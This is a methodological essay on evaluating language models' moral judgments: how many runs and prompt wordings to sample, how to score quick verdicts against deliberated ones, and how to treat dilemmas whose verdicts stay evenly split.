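The variance formula treats the wordings as a random sample from a larger population. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) likewise treats three prompting strategies as a sample of the common ones. Psychologists use the term *fixed-effect fallacy* for the mistake of treating a few sampled items as if they were the whole population. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that studies of language models often make this mistake by treating a single output as representative of everything a prompt might produce.

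But nobody has a list of all reasonable wordings to sample from at random. Twelve wordings written by one person will probably resemble each other more than twelve written by different people. The estimated wording variance will then be too small, and a margin of error meant to cover all reasonable wordings will be too narrow.

Alternatively, the evaluator can define the reference as the average verdict share over a stated set of wordings. If they use the whole set, the wording term drops out of the formula. The estimate from twelve wordings with one run each would then have a variance of 0.0158 instead of 0.0175. If they use a random sample of the set, the wording term shrinks by the fraction sampled. With four of twelve wordings and three runs each, it falls by a third, from 0.0050 to 0.0033.

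This average depends on which wordings are in the set and how they are weighted. If nine of the twelve are phrased in terms of whether an act is permissible and three in terms of whether it is wrong, weighting all twelve equally gives the first phrasing three times the weight of the second. The evaluator could balance the two phrasings, or weight them by how often users phrase questions each way, if that is known. Option order is easier to handle because two answers have only two possible orders, and the set can include both.

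A fixed set of wordings supports a narrower claim, but one the evaluator can defend. The evaluator should publish the wordings with the results and show how much the share varied between them, so that readers can judge how it might change under other wordings.

### From pilot to final allocation

An evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Write about twelve wordings. Keep the facts, the possible answers and the amount of reasoning the same in all of them.
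2. Ask at least two people who haven't seen any verdicts to check that the wordings pose the same question. They judge meaning, not morality, so the reference still doesn't depend on human moral opinion.
3. Prepare each wording in eight versions by crossing the direction of the question ("permissible" or "wrong"), the order of the options and the labels. For each run, pick one of the eight at random.
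4. Run a pilot on about 30 questions, including some close ones, with four wordings and ten runs of each. This takes 1,200 calls.
5. Estimate the two variances and divide the remaining budget accordingly.

Wordings need to be tested on the model as well as read over. One of Messing's five prompts for MMLU left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses ran too long and were cut off. Messing excluded that prompt. Keeping it and scoring the truncated responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to the prompt from 2.7% to 70%.

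Suppose "permissible" wins 9, 8, 6 and 5 of the ten runs under four wordings of *Letter*. The share times one minus the share averages 0.185 across the wordings, and multiplying this by 10/9 to correct for the small number of runs gives a run variance of 0.206. The four shares have a sample variance of 0.033. Because each share comes from ten runs, chance alone contributes a tenth of the run variance, or 0.021. That is more than half of the variance between the shares, and subtracting it leaves a wording variance of about 0.013.

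An estimate from one question is very unreliable. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which studies how often chatbots recommend brands, gave a best estimate of 56 runs to reliably tell apart five versions of one question, but its data were compatible with anything from 19 to no finite number. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) likewise found that three phrasings give a useful but imprecise estimate of the variance between phrasings. The evaluator should therefore average the estimates over all the pilot questions, including negative estimates. If all the questions use the same four wordings, though, adding questions gives no information about the effect of a fifth.

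For a fixed number of calls, the formula always favours more wordings with fewer runs each, because the run term depends only on the total. The real limit is the work of writing and checking. If adding a wording costs as much as *c* runs, the best number of runs per wording is

√(*c* × run variance/wording variance).

With variances of 0.19 and 0.02, this gives three runs per wording if a new wording costs as much as one run, and about ten if it costs as much as ten. Instructions that work for all 200 dilemmas cost very little per question, so one run per wording is often best after the pilot. (The pilot itself needs at least two runs per wording, since otherwise the two variances can't be separated.)

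Sauter and Schirmer made 60 calls per dilemma, using three forms of each question, two option orders and ten repetitions of each combination. If their six combinations varied as much as the wordings of *Letter*, those calls would be equivalent to about 32 independent runs.

Messing tested pilot-guided allocation on MMLU, which has an answer key, so the error could be measured directly. Asking every question three times under one prompt produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as following the pilot. Most of the pilot-guided allocation's advantage came from using more questions. Once all the available questions were in use, averaging over prompts reduced the error further, to about half that of a single prompt at the larger budgets.

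The stopping rules from the previous section still work if each run picks its wording at random from the whole fixed set. The runs are then independent draws from the verdict distribution averaged over wordings, and the guarantee applies to the majority verdict of that average. The guarantee fails if the evaluator finishes one wording before starting the next, because sampling might stop before the other wordings are tried.

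The evaluator should store the share for each wording along with the average. An average of 0.60 for "permissible" may come from twelve wordings all close to 0.60, or from six at 0.90 and six at 0.30. In the second case the model leans clearly one way or the other under every wording, which can't be seen from the average alone.

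## Majority verdict or probability distribution

After the runs, the evaluator has verdict counts for each question, such as 14 "permissible" and 6 "not permissible" for *Letter*. They can reduce the counts to a majority verdict or keep the whole distribution.

### What each summary keeps

Suppose a model update lowers the share of runs with the verdict "permissible" from 0.55 to 0.45 on one dilemma and from 0.95 to 0.55 on another. An evaluator who stored only majority verdicts would record a change on the first dilemma and none on the second, although the share fell four times as far on the second.

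With three or more possible answers, the majority verdict can also contradict what most runs agree on. If 40% of runs call an act "fine", 30% "somewhat wrong" and 30% "seriously wrong", the most common verdict is "fine", even though 60% of runs call the act at least somewhat wrong.

A majority verdict suits a test of decisions. A model that screens expense claims has to approve or reject each one, so the evaluator mainly needs to know which it would choose on reflection. If the shares are far from even, reducing them to a majority verdict loses little, because it rarely matters whether the share on *Spare Key* is 0.95 or 0.97.

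A distribution suits tests of confidence or hedging. If a model tells a user that leaving the warning out of the letter is "clearly fine", but three in ten reference runs reach the opposite verdict, the majority verdict supports "fine" and only the distribution shows that "clearly" is too strong. Distributions are also better for tracking a model across versions, because they show changes too small to reverse the majority verdict.

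The two summaries need different numbers of runs. On *Spare Key*, a single run nearly always gives the majority verdict, but estimating the share to within 5 percentage points takes about 73 runs. On *Diary*, no number of runs can find a majority verdict, but about 100 are enough to estimate the share to within 10 points. An evaluator who wants the distribution also has to fix the number of runs in advance, because stopping early inflates the leading share. Storing the counts is best in either case, because the evaluator can work out the majority verdict from them later, but not the reverse.

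### What a 70% share means

A share of 0.70 for "permissible" means only that this procedure, with this model and these wordings, ends in "permissible" about seven times in ten.

One such reading is that the model is 70% confident, or has what philosophers call a *credence* of 70% in the claim. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) argues that it is unclear whether language models have credences, and that answer frequencies would be an uncertain guide to them even if they did. A credence would presumably be stored in the model's weights, whereas the frequencies also depend on settings the user chooses, such as temperature. Standard settings remove that distortion, but nobody has yet described a mechanism that would make frequencies track credences.

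Another, simpler reason to keep verdict share and confidence apart is that neither determines the other. Someone who is 70% confident that an act is permissible, and who must give a one-word verdict, will sensibly say "permissible" every time, giving a verdict share of 1.00. Conversely, a share of 0.70 can come from ten runs that each end in complete confidence, seven on one side and three on the other.

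The share of runs that call an act wrong also doesn't measure how wrong the act is. Every run might agree that it is wrong to eat a colleague's yogurt, and only 80% might agree that it is wrong to break a strike, but that wouldn't make eating the yogurt the worse act. To measure how severely a model judges an act, the evaluator has to ask for a rating, as Huang did with the graded scale.

A third misreading is to treat the share as the fraction of reasonable people who would agree. Sauter and Schirmer asked 132 people about 20 of their dilemmas and compared the answers with those of 22 models. On 60% of the dilemmas, between 30% and 70% of people chose to break the moral rule. The shares of the GPT and Claude 4.5 models fell in that range on at most 20% of the dilemmas, so these models usually favored one side strongly, including on cases that divided people. The survey was small, most participants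 were young Europeans, and the instructions told them to go with their gut feeling, so it is a poor measure of what reasonable people would think after reflection. But the difference is too large to read a model's share as the fraction of reasonable people who would agree.

A model's verdicts can also be evenly divided for reasons other than the difficulty of the case. Two older, smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, had shares in the middle range about as often as the people did. Yet when Sauter and Schirmer sorted each dilemma into "break the rule", "keep the rule" or "ambiguous", these models matched the human category only 30% to 35% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Their divided verdicts look more like noise than a sign that the case is close.

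### Votes, stated probabilities and ratings

The evaluator can get a number between 0 and 1 by counting verdicts, or by asking each run to state a probability or a rating and averaging the answers. The two methods can give conflicting results. Suppose five runs on *Letter* put the probability that the omission is permissible at 0.55, 0.60, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.10. Four of the five are above 0.5, so the vote is 80% for "permissible", but the average is 0.48, slightly below 0.5.

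The majority vote ignores how weakly the four runs lean. The average accounts for this, but it lets one extreme run outweigh several mild ones and assumes that 0.60 means the same thing in every run. The meaning of the probability also depends on the wording, because "How likely is it that this is permissible?" and "What fraction of people would call this permissible?" are different questions.

The best evidence for averaging comes from models that grade the quality of text. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had four models score chatbot replies on a scale from 1 to 9. They compared the score each model considered most likely with the average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. In 92 of 120 comparisons across this and two other formats, the average matched human preferences more often.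 Using the average raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on one benchmark from 72.2% to 79.3% when it scored replies one at a time without reasoning first.

Much of the gain came from ties. In 35% of Llama's comparisons, both replies had the same most likely score, and in 69% of those cases the better reply still had the higher average. Averaging therefore makes sense when the evaluator is measuring a degree, such as how serious a wrong is. There is less reason to expect the same gain when the answers are "permissible" and "not permissible", which have no scale between them.

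Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, directly compared counting a model's answers with asking it for probabilities. The models predicted how human annotators had divided over hate speech, emotions in online posts and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. In one condition, the model stated what proportion of annotators would choose a label. In the other, it named the most likely label in each of ten runs, and the researchers counted the answers. On items that had divided the annotators, the stated proportions were closer to the real ones in 98% of the comparisons. Counting was usually better at predicting the majority label.

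The two conditions asked different questions, so this result is weaker evidence against counting than it looks. If a model can predict that annotators split 60–40 but is asked for the most likely label, it should give the same label all ten times. Its counts would then not reflect the split, even though the model made no mistake. An evaluator who wants to know about human disagreement should ask about it directly.

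For a deliberation-based reference, the evaluator wants to know how the model's own verdicts are distributed, and models are not good at reporting this. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could describe in words the range of answers they would give to a question. Even reasoning models struggled, but sampling many answers first and having the model summarize them worked. Counting sampled verdicts is therefore the right default for the reference. Stated probabilities are still worth collecting, because the evaluator can then check whether the confidence a model expresses to users matches how consistently it reaches the verdict.

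### How temperature changes the shares

At temperature *T*, the probability of a token with raw score *x* is proportional to exp(*x*/*T*). When a model answers in one token and there are two possible answers, this raises the odds between them to the power 1/*T*. Suppose a quick verdict on *Letter* is "permissible" with probability 0.70 at a temperature of 1, which is odds of 7 to 3. The same model then gives these shares at other temperatures:

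| Temperature | Share of "permissible" |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.60 |

The model is the same in every row, but an evaluator sampling at temperature 0.25 could report near-unanimity, while one sampling at temperature 2 could report a nearly even split.

Another common setting, top-*p*, has a similar effect. It restricts the draw to the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose total probability exceeds *p*. With *p* set to 0.6, "permissible" passes the threshold on its own, so the model would never answer anything else.

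In this simple case the majority verdict stays the same at every temperature, though it may not with a long chain of reasoning. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* suggests a temperature of 1 and a top-*p* of 1 as the least arbitrary choice, since these settings reproduce the probabilities the model learned in training. They are a good choice for studying the model itself, but to study how a product behaves, the evaluator should use the product's settings. Either way, quick and deliberated shares are comparable only if the settings are the same for both.

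### Scoring one distribution against another

Suppose the deliberated share on *Letter* is 0.70, and the evaluator samples the quick verdict many times to get a quick share. There are four common ways to score the quick share against the reference.

*Agreement with the majority* asks whether the two majority verdicts match. (When the reference is an estimate, this score needs a correction, which comes later.)

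The *Brier score* treats the quick share as a forecast of a single deliberated verdict, which counts as 1 if it is "permissible" and 0 if it is "not permissible". The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the verdict, averaged over the deliberated runs, so lower is better. If 70% of the deliberated verdicts are "permissible" and the quick share is 0.90, the score is 0.7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.25.

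*Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' shares of each answer. With two answers, it equals the gap between the two shares of "permissible", here 0.20. It is also the smallest fraction of runs whose verdicts would have to change to turn one distribution into the other.

*Jensen-Shannon divergence*, a measure from information theory, compares each distribution with the average of the two, which here is 0.80 for "permissible" and 0.20 for "not permissible". For each distribution, we divide each answer's share by its share in the average, take the base-2 logarithm, and add up the logarithms, weighted by the distribution's own shares. This gives 0.041 for the deliberated distribution and 0.053 for the quick one. The divergence is the mean of these two values, 0.047. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in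 common. Some studies instead report its square root, called the Jensen-Shannon distance.

The table applies all four to *Letter*:

| Quick share | Same majority? | Brier score | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | yes | 0.300 | 0.30 | 0.169 |
| 0.90 | yes | 0.250 | 0.20 | 0.047 |
| 0.70 | yes | 0.210 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | yes | 0.233 | 0.15 | 0.017 |
| 0.45 | no | 0.273 | 0.25 | 0.047 |

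Quick shares of 0.90 and 0.45 have the same divergence, although only 0.90 agrees with the majority. The model that always outputs "permissible" has the worst results in the table on all three distribution scores, even though its majority verdict is right.

Scores also differ in the behaviour they reward. If the evaluator checks individual quick verdicts against the majority, a model that always says "permissible" is scored as right every time, while a model that reproduces the deliberated distribution exactly is scored as right only 70% of the time. Wang and colleagues point out more generally that accuracy rewards choosing an answer outright whenever its probability is above 50%, while a squared-error score is best when the stated confidence matches the true probability. Training a model to agree with the majority would therefore teach it not to hedge.

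The Brier score equals the squared gap between the two shares plus *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the deliberated share. The second term is a floor that depends on the question, so a perfect match scores 0.21 on *Letter* but 0.048 on *Spare Key*. Averages over different sets of dilemmas are therefore comparable only if the evaluator subtracts the floor, which leaves the squared gap.

Jensen-Shannon divergence gives extra weight to differences between probabilities near 0 or 1. A gap between 0.50 and 0.70 counts as 0.030, while a gap between 0.80 and 1.00 counts as 0.108. This is useful if it matters whether the model ever reaches a certain verdict. Otherwise the squared gap is the better choice because it is easier to explain and, more importantly, to correct for chance.

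### Small samples exaggerate differences

Suppose the quick and deliberated procedures are identical on *Letter*, both with a true share of 0.70, and the evaluator draws ten runs of each. Each estimated share has a variance of 0.21/10 = 0.021. The variances add, so sampling noise alone gives an expected squared difference of 0.042 between the two estimates, about the same as the squared difference for a real gap of 20 points (0.040).

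Adding more dilemmas won't remove the bias, because squared differences are never negative and so the errors can't cancel. The bias is also largest on close questions, and is only 0.0095 on *Spare Key*. An uncorrected score would therefore make quick and deliberated verdicts appear to diverge most on close questions, even if deliberation had no effect on the model's verdicts.

The correction from the test for a sufficient reasoning budget fixes this by subtracting *s*(1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1) for each estimated share *s*. The quick and deliberated shares may come from different numbers of runs, as long as each correction uses its own *n*. On average, *s*(1 − *s*) is slightly too small, by a factor of (*n* − 1)/*n*, and dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* cancels this exactly.

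If nine of ten quick runs and seven of ten deliberated runs say "permissible", the raw squared difference is 0.040. Subtracting the corrections, 0.010 for the quick runs and 0.023 for the deliberated ones, leaves 0.007, so chance would produce most of the apparent disagreement. The correction needs at least two runs on each side, so comparing distributions takes more than one quick verdict per question.

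Total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence have the same problem. For two identical procedures like those above, they average about 0.16 and 0.04. Neither has such a simple exact correction. The evaluator can estimate the effect of chance by pooling the 20 verdicts, splitting them at random into two groups of ten, computing the score, and repeating this many times. Subtracting the average of these scores is reasonable when the real difference is small, but it overcorrects total variation when the difference is large, because chance then adds much less to the score than it does in the shuffled groups.

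### Does a narrow distribution show moral confidence?

Two studies from 2026 give reasons to doubt that 98% agreement among deliberated runs shows the model has thought the matter through and found the answer clear.

Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied questions on which people disagree about what a text implies, each answered by 100 people. They gave these questions to seven open reasoning models and measured the probability each model assigned to each possible answer before and after reasoning. They also inserted one model's reasoning into another to find out whether the result depended on the text of the reasoning or on the model that received it.

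On one of the three sets of questions, the reasoning text explained 99% of the variation in how accurate the models' likeliest answers were, so models that read the same reasoning nearly always ended up equally accurate. The text explained only 9% of the variation in how closely the models' probabilities matched the spread of human answers, while the identity of the model explained 83%. With the first nine-tenths of the reasoning in place, the text explained 65% of the variation in accuracy. Adding the final tenth, where the reasoning usually states its conclusion, raised this to 99%.

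Reasoning brought the probabilities closer to the human ones in 19 of 21 combinations of model and question set. But the probability left over for the other answers depended mostly on the model's prior tendencies, so it would be a mistake to read it as the result of weighing the alternatives.

These questions were about language rather than morality, and Chen and colleagues read the probabilities after a single chain of reasoning, which is not the same as measuring the share of runs that reach each verdict. On *Diary*, a model might end every run 99% certain, half the time on each side. Any one run would then look decisive, and only a count over many runs would reveal the even split. Wang and colleagues' finding that a short explanation made their models' scores less spread out has the same limitation. Counting verdicts over many independent runs avoids this problem, which is a good reason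 to prefer it to reading probabilities off one run.

The other study suggests the runs may be more alike than the question warrants. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed a small open model, Olmo 3, through post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. At each stage they drew 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Averaged over 15 tasks, the finished reasoning model kept 38% of the raw model's diversity, and a version trained to answer directly kept 34%. The reasoning model lost more on PRISM, a set of prompts about values and contested topics, where its diversity fell by 78%.

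Most of the reasoning model's loss of diversity came when it was trained to imitate reasoning written by just two other models. Switching its reasoning off lowered its accuracy on hard tasks but did not restore the diversity, so the narrowing was already in the weights before the model began reasoning about a question.

Less diversity isn't always bad. On one programming test, over 90% of the lost diversity came from removing wrong answers. But on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, for every model a vote over 16 answers was less accurate than a single answer, because the models had converged on the misconception.

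Karouzos and colleagues measured the text of the answers rather than their verdicts. On PRISM, the reasoning model's answers had become similar in wording and topic but still contradicted each other more often than they agreed. So we can't infer that moral verdict shares narrow by anything like 78%. But the finding is consistent with the decisive shares that Sauter and Schirmer found in newer models, and which they think probably result from training that penalizes non-committal answers. It is also consistent with *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), in which models hardly ever expressed indecision about moral dilemmas, even when the task allowed it, and people expressed it significantly more often.

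A narrow deliberated distribution may therefore reflect strong reasons, a habit of decisiveness from training, or both. The evaluator can look for signs of each. If the quick distribution is just as narrow, deliberation didn't produce the agreement between runs. If the agreement disappears under a fair rewording, it wasn't very robust. The evaluator can also include a few dilemmas that are balanced by design, such as a choice between two patients who differ only in name. If the model picks the same patient in 95% of runs, its verdicts can be consistent even when there is no reason to prefer either option.

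The distribution can be widened on purpose. In *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason from the viewpoints of several people with a stake in the question, and found that adding roles, up to about three, increased the number of distinct opinions. This may well improve deliberation, but the resulting shares depend on which roles are included, so they are no better as a measure of the model's confidence.

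### Pooling scores by reliability

Another summary combines ratings from several models, giving more weight to those that seem more reliable. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 42,501 dilemmas from the Reddit forum. Four or five models rated the acceptability of the conduct in each dilemma from 0 to 1 under each of five moral outlooks, including deontology and utilitarianism.

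The method assumes that each case has a hidden label, acceptable or unacceptable, and that each model's ratings cluster around one value for acceptable cases and another for unacceptable ones. It alternates between two steps:

1. Given the current estimate of how each model rates the two kinds of case, compute the probability that each case is acceptable.
2. Given those probabilities, re-estimate each model's typical ratings and their spread.

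The steps repeat until the estimates converge. A model's ratings count for more if they separate the two groups cleanly. GPT-4o mini's ratings centred on 0.66 for acceptable cases and 0.42 for unacceptable ones, while those of the older Llama-2-13B centred on 0.53 and 0.40. By these estimates, a rating of 0.4 from GPT-4o mini multiplies the odds that a case is unacceptable by nearly seven, while the same rating from Llama-2-13B multiplies them by less than two.

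Weighting protects the result from a useless model. When the researchers added a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random, its extreme ratings dominated a simple average but had little effect on the weighted result.

However, the pooled probability is easy to misread. If all four models in the first experiment rate a case at only 0.6, the published estimates imply a pooled probability above 99%, assuming the two labels were initially equally likely. The method treats each rating as separate evidence about the hidden label, so four mild ratings combine into near certainty. For a case like *Diary*, which may have no single right label, that certainty comes from the method's assumptions.

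The more serious problem is that the method rewards conformity. It has no outside measure of reliability, so it treats a model as reliable when its ratings fit the group's pattern. If four models' ratings leave out the teenager's interest in privacy and a fifth model's ratings include it, the method will treat the fifth as unreliable and give it less weight. Models trained on similar data probably share many such omissions, but the calculation treats their ratings as independent given the label, so two near-copies of one model would in effect count as two votes.

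Yuan and colleagues then retrained the outlier, Llama-2-13B, by adjusting how it represents words such as "deontology". This raised its agreement with the group under that outlook from 38 to 59 on a 100-point scale. They regard such an improvement as a sign that the consensus contains coherent moral knowledge. It shows that the consensus has a pattern a model can learn, but a shared prejudice has a learnable pattern too. The same procedure failed on a group of four Llama models, which agreed too little for a consensus to form. The researchers say they aim for coherence rather than correctness, and that they don't yet know what would make one moral consensus better than another.

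Pooling different models also means that the reference no longer measures one model's own reflection. An evaluator could apply the same weighting to the wordings or forms of deliberation used with a single model. On *Letter*, this would tend to give less weight to the wordings that most often led to "not permissible", which may be the ones that bring the old warning into the model's deliberation. Equal weights, fixed in advance, are safer unless the evaluator has evidence of reliability other than agreement.

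## What to do with questions that stay split

On *Diary*, half the runs end in "permissible" and half in "not permissible", so there is no majority verdict to score a quick verdict against. Before deciding how to treat such a question, the evaluator should find out why it is split, because some causes can be fixed.

### Finding the cause

A question may appear split because the evaluator drew too few runs, because different wordings pull the model in opposite directions, or because the runs stop before their verdicts settle. The question may also leave out a fact, so that the model assumes different things in different runs. If a split remains after checks for all of these, we can call it *durable*. The table applies the checks to *Diary*, with invented results.

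| Check | Result that points to a fixable cause | Result on *Diary* |
|---|---|---|
| Draw more runs, up to 200 | One answer takes a clear lead | 104 of 200 runs say "permissible" |
| Compare the wordings | The share is high under some and low under others | 54 of 100 when asked if it is permissible, 50 of 100 when asked if it is wrong |
| Double the reasoning budget, twice | The share moves away from one half | 0.50, then 0.48, then 0.49 |
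| State the missing fact both ways | Each version gets a settled verdict | 0.55 and 0.46 |

No number of runs can prove an exact tie, so the evaluator must decide in advance what counts as close. One option is to call a question close if the whole 95% interval for its share lies between 40% and 60%. At 52–48 after 100 runs, *Diary* has an interval of 42% to 62% and should be labeled "too few runs". At 104–96 after 200 runs, its interval is 45% to 59%, so it counts as close.

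Comparing the wordings needs no new runs. If 82 of 100 runs had accepted reading the diary under one form of the question and 22 of 100 under the other, the total would also have been 104, but the verdict would have depended on the form. If the two forms turn out to be different questions, they need separate references. Otherwise the balanced share remains the reference, with a note that the verdict depends heavily on the form.

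A small change in wording can change the verdict on a close case. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* describes a post by a man who questioned his girlfriend's wish for a cup of tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models said no one was at fault. The researchers then replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four switched to blaming him.

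The evaluator can reuse the doubling test for the length check. In that test, the share on *Diary* stayed close to 0.50 from 2,000 tokens upwards.

Using a debate to break the tie can produce a verdict without resolving the question. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel et al., 2025) tested five models, all now old, on questions that divide people, including moral dilemmas, and always allowed a neutral answer. On moral dilemmas, nearly all the models chose the neutral answer less often when judging a debate between two copies of themselves than when answering directly. Swapping in other models as debaters hardly changed the judges' rate of neutral answers, which suggests that the rate depended more on the judge than on the arguments.

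Missing facts are the hardest cause of a split to spot, because models rarely point them out. The Reddit forum in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study has a standard label for "more information needed", but the models withheld a verdict in only 0.2% and 2.0% of cases under the two altered prompts that still asked for a label. They withheld one far more often when they saw the dilemma without instructions.

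The evaluator can read, say, 20 runs from each side and list the assumptions in them. On *Diary*, the runs that end in "permissible" might tend to include the assumption that the parent has already tried to talk to the teenager. This doesn't show that the assumption caused the verdict, since the model may generate an assumption to fit a verdict it was already likely to give. A better test is to run two new versions of the question, one in which the parent has tried to talk to the teenager and one in which the parent hasn't. Shares of 0.90 and 0.15 would mean that *Diary* combined two settled questions. Shares of 0.55 and 0.46 would mean that the missing fact explains little of the split.

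These checks take 500 runs per question: 100 extra runs, 100 more at each of two larger budgets, and 100 on each of the two versions of the missing fact. Fifty split questions would need 25,000 runs, so it may be sensible to diagnose only a random sample of the questions and report how often each cause turned up.

### What a durable split may mean

A durable split shows that the procedure favours neither answer, but it could have several causes. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and it names two ways in which such a prediction can fail. *Spread* means that the answer is unpredictable, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* means that the person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone wouldn't want the banana if they got it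 but would complain if they didn't. Yudkowsky called these quantities ad hoc and, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, considered the whole proposal obsolete almost immediately, but the distinction is still useful here.

An even split between runs is a case of spread. To look for muddle, the evaluator can ask each run whether the parent may read the diary and whether the parent may leave it unread. A run that answers no to both may be contradicting itself, although some philosophers believe in genuine moral dilemmas, in which every available option is wrong.

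The pair of questions also shows how much the runs disagree. If half say the parent must read the diary and half say the parent must not, the disagreement is complete. If half say the parent must not read it and half say either choice is fine, the disagreement is much smaller. The original question gives a 50–50 split in both cases.

A split can also hide whether the model sees strong reasons on both sides or hardly any on either. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person who judges by several priorities, such as saving the most lives and protecting family. It totals the weighted reasons for each option separately. If both totals are small, the person is *indifferent*, as when a runaway trolley will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich. If the totals are large and similar, the person is *in conflict*, as when the trolley will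 hit either the person's mother or 1,000 strangers.

On *Diary*, the reasons might add up to 0.45 for reading and 0.40 against. The sum, 0.85, is large and the difference, 0.05, is small by comparison, so this is conflict. For the question of whether to put the diary back face up or face down, both totals might be 0.02. Forced choices could split evenly on both questions. Flanigan and Si's model describes people, but an evaluator can borrow the idea by asking in each run for separate ratings, from 0 to 10, of how strong the reasons are on each side.

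Even if the ratings show conflict, philosophers would disagree about what kind it is. One possibility is ordinary moral uncertainty, meaning that reading the diary is either permissible or not, but the model can't determine which.

A question may also stay split because the two options are *on a par*, a term from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Such options are comparable, but neither is better and they are not exactly equal. The usual argument for parity is that a small improvement to one option doesn't settle the choice, as it would if the two were equal. An evaluator could add a minor point in favour of reading, for example that the parent will read only the last page, and see whether the share of verdicts for reading jumps. The test is weak, though, because a model whose weighting of the reasons varies from run to run would also show only a small change.

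The split could also reflect indeterminacy. "Permissible" may be vague, like "tall", and *Diary* may be a borderline case with no fact of the matter. If so, the share should rise gradually as the teenager misses more days of school. But an uncertain model could produce the same gradual rise.

Finally, the model may have two stable lines of argument, one that starts from the teenager's safety and one that starts from privacy, and chance may decide which one a run follows. The evaluator can test this by showing each finished run the best argument from the other side and asking it to reconsider. If most runs keep their verdicts, the two lines are stable. If most end up on the same side, the original runs left out an important consideration. If runs on both sides switch, the model may be following whichever argument it saw last.

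These readings have different consequences for scoring. If the model is uncertain about a question that has an answer, one of the two verdicts is wrong, so accepting both would be a mistake. Parity doesn't justify accepting both either, at least when the question is about permissibility. If reading the diary and leaving it unread are on a par, the parent may presumably do either, so the right answer is "permissible". Accepting either answer makes more sense when the question asks which option to choose, or when it is indeterminate whether the word "permissible" applies to the case.

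### How the treatment changes the score

Suppose a harder set of 200 questions has 150 settled questions and 50 split ones. Model A's quick verdicts match the reference on 96% of the settled questions and match the sample majority, however narrow, on 60% of the split ones. Model B's match on 92% and 80%. The evaluator could force a majority on every question, drop the split questions, or accept either answer to them:

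| Treatment of split questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Force a majority | (144 + 30)/200 = 87% | (138 + 40)/200 = 89% |
| Drop them | 144/150 = 96% | 138/150 = 92% |
| Accept either answer | (144 + 50)/200 = 97% | (138 + 50)/200 = 94% |

Model A's score varies by 10 points although its verdicts are the same in every row. The ranking also changes, since B is ahead only when the evaluator forces a majority.

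Forcing a majority keeps every question and needs no extra rule. It may be unavoidable when testing a product that has to approve or reject each case. But when the true share is 0.50, any model will match the sample majority only about half the time. If that were true of all 50 split questions, a model that was right on all 150 settled ones would still score only 87.5% on average. Model A's 30 matches out of 50 are weak evidence of agreement, because coin flips would match at least that many about 10% of the time. Model B's 40 out of 50 would be very unlikely by chance, which suggests that many of the "split" questions lean one way and that more runs would settle them.

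Dropping the split questions makes the score easy to interpret, because every remaining question has a reference verdict. But the evidence mostly supports the objection that this discards the cases of greatest moral interest. The 21 scenarios on which Madur's five models disagreed included torture in a ticking-bomb case, harmless taboos, gene editing and autonomous weapons. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's data, 54% of "no one at fault" verdicts and 51% of "everyone at fault" verdicts flipped when the researchers edited the post, compared with 9% of verdicts that blamed only the other party. A test set without unstable cases would therefore contain mostly conflicts in which one side is clearly to blame.

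Medical researchers face the same problem when a diagnostic test gives an unclear result. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) explains that leaving out these patients can remove the people who are between healthy and ill. The clear cases remain, so the test looks more accurate than it would be in practice.

But the objection isn't a reason to force a verdict. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends counting each unclear result as an error, so as not to overstate accuracy, but Stahlmann and colleagues cite evidence that this also gives substantially biased estimates. It is better to keep the split questions in the study and report them separately. A settled question can also be of great moral interest, for example if every run overlooks the same person's rights.

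Accepting either answer avoids penalising a model for taking a reasonable side. Its main weakness is that it rewards poor measurement. If the evaluator drew so few runs that 100 of the 200 questions stayed open, and Model A still matched 96% of the rest, its score would rise to 98%.

An even split also doesn't show that the model finds both answers reasonable. When human raters have to choose one answer, a 50–50 split could come from raters who each accept only one answer, or from raters who accept both and pick one at random. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that forced choices can't distinguish these cases, even if nobody makes a mistake. A "maybe" option for raters who find both answers reasonable solves the problem, and the evaluator can offer the same option in the deliberated runs.

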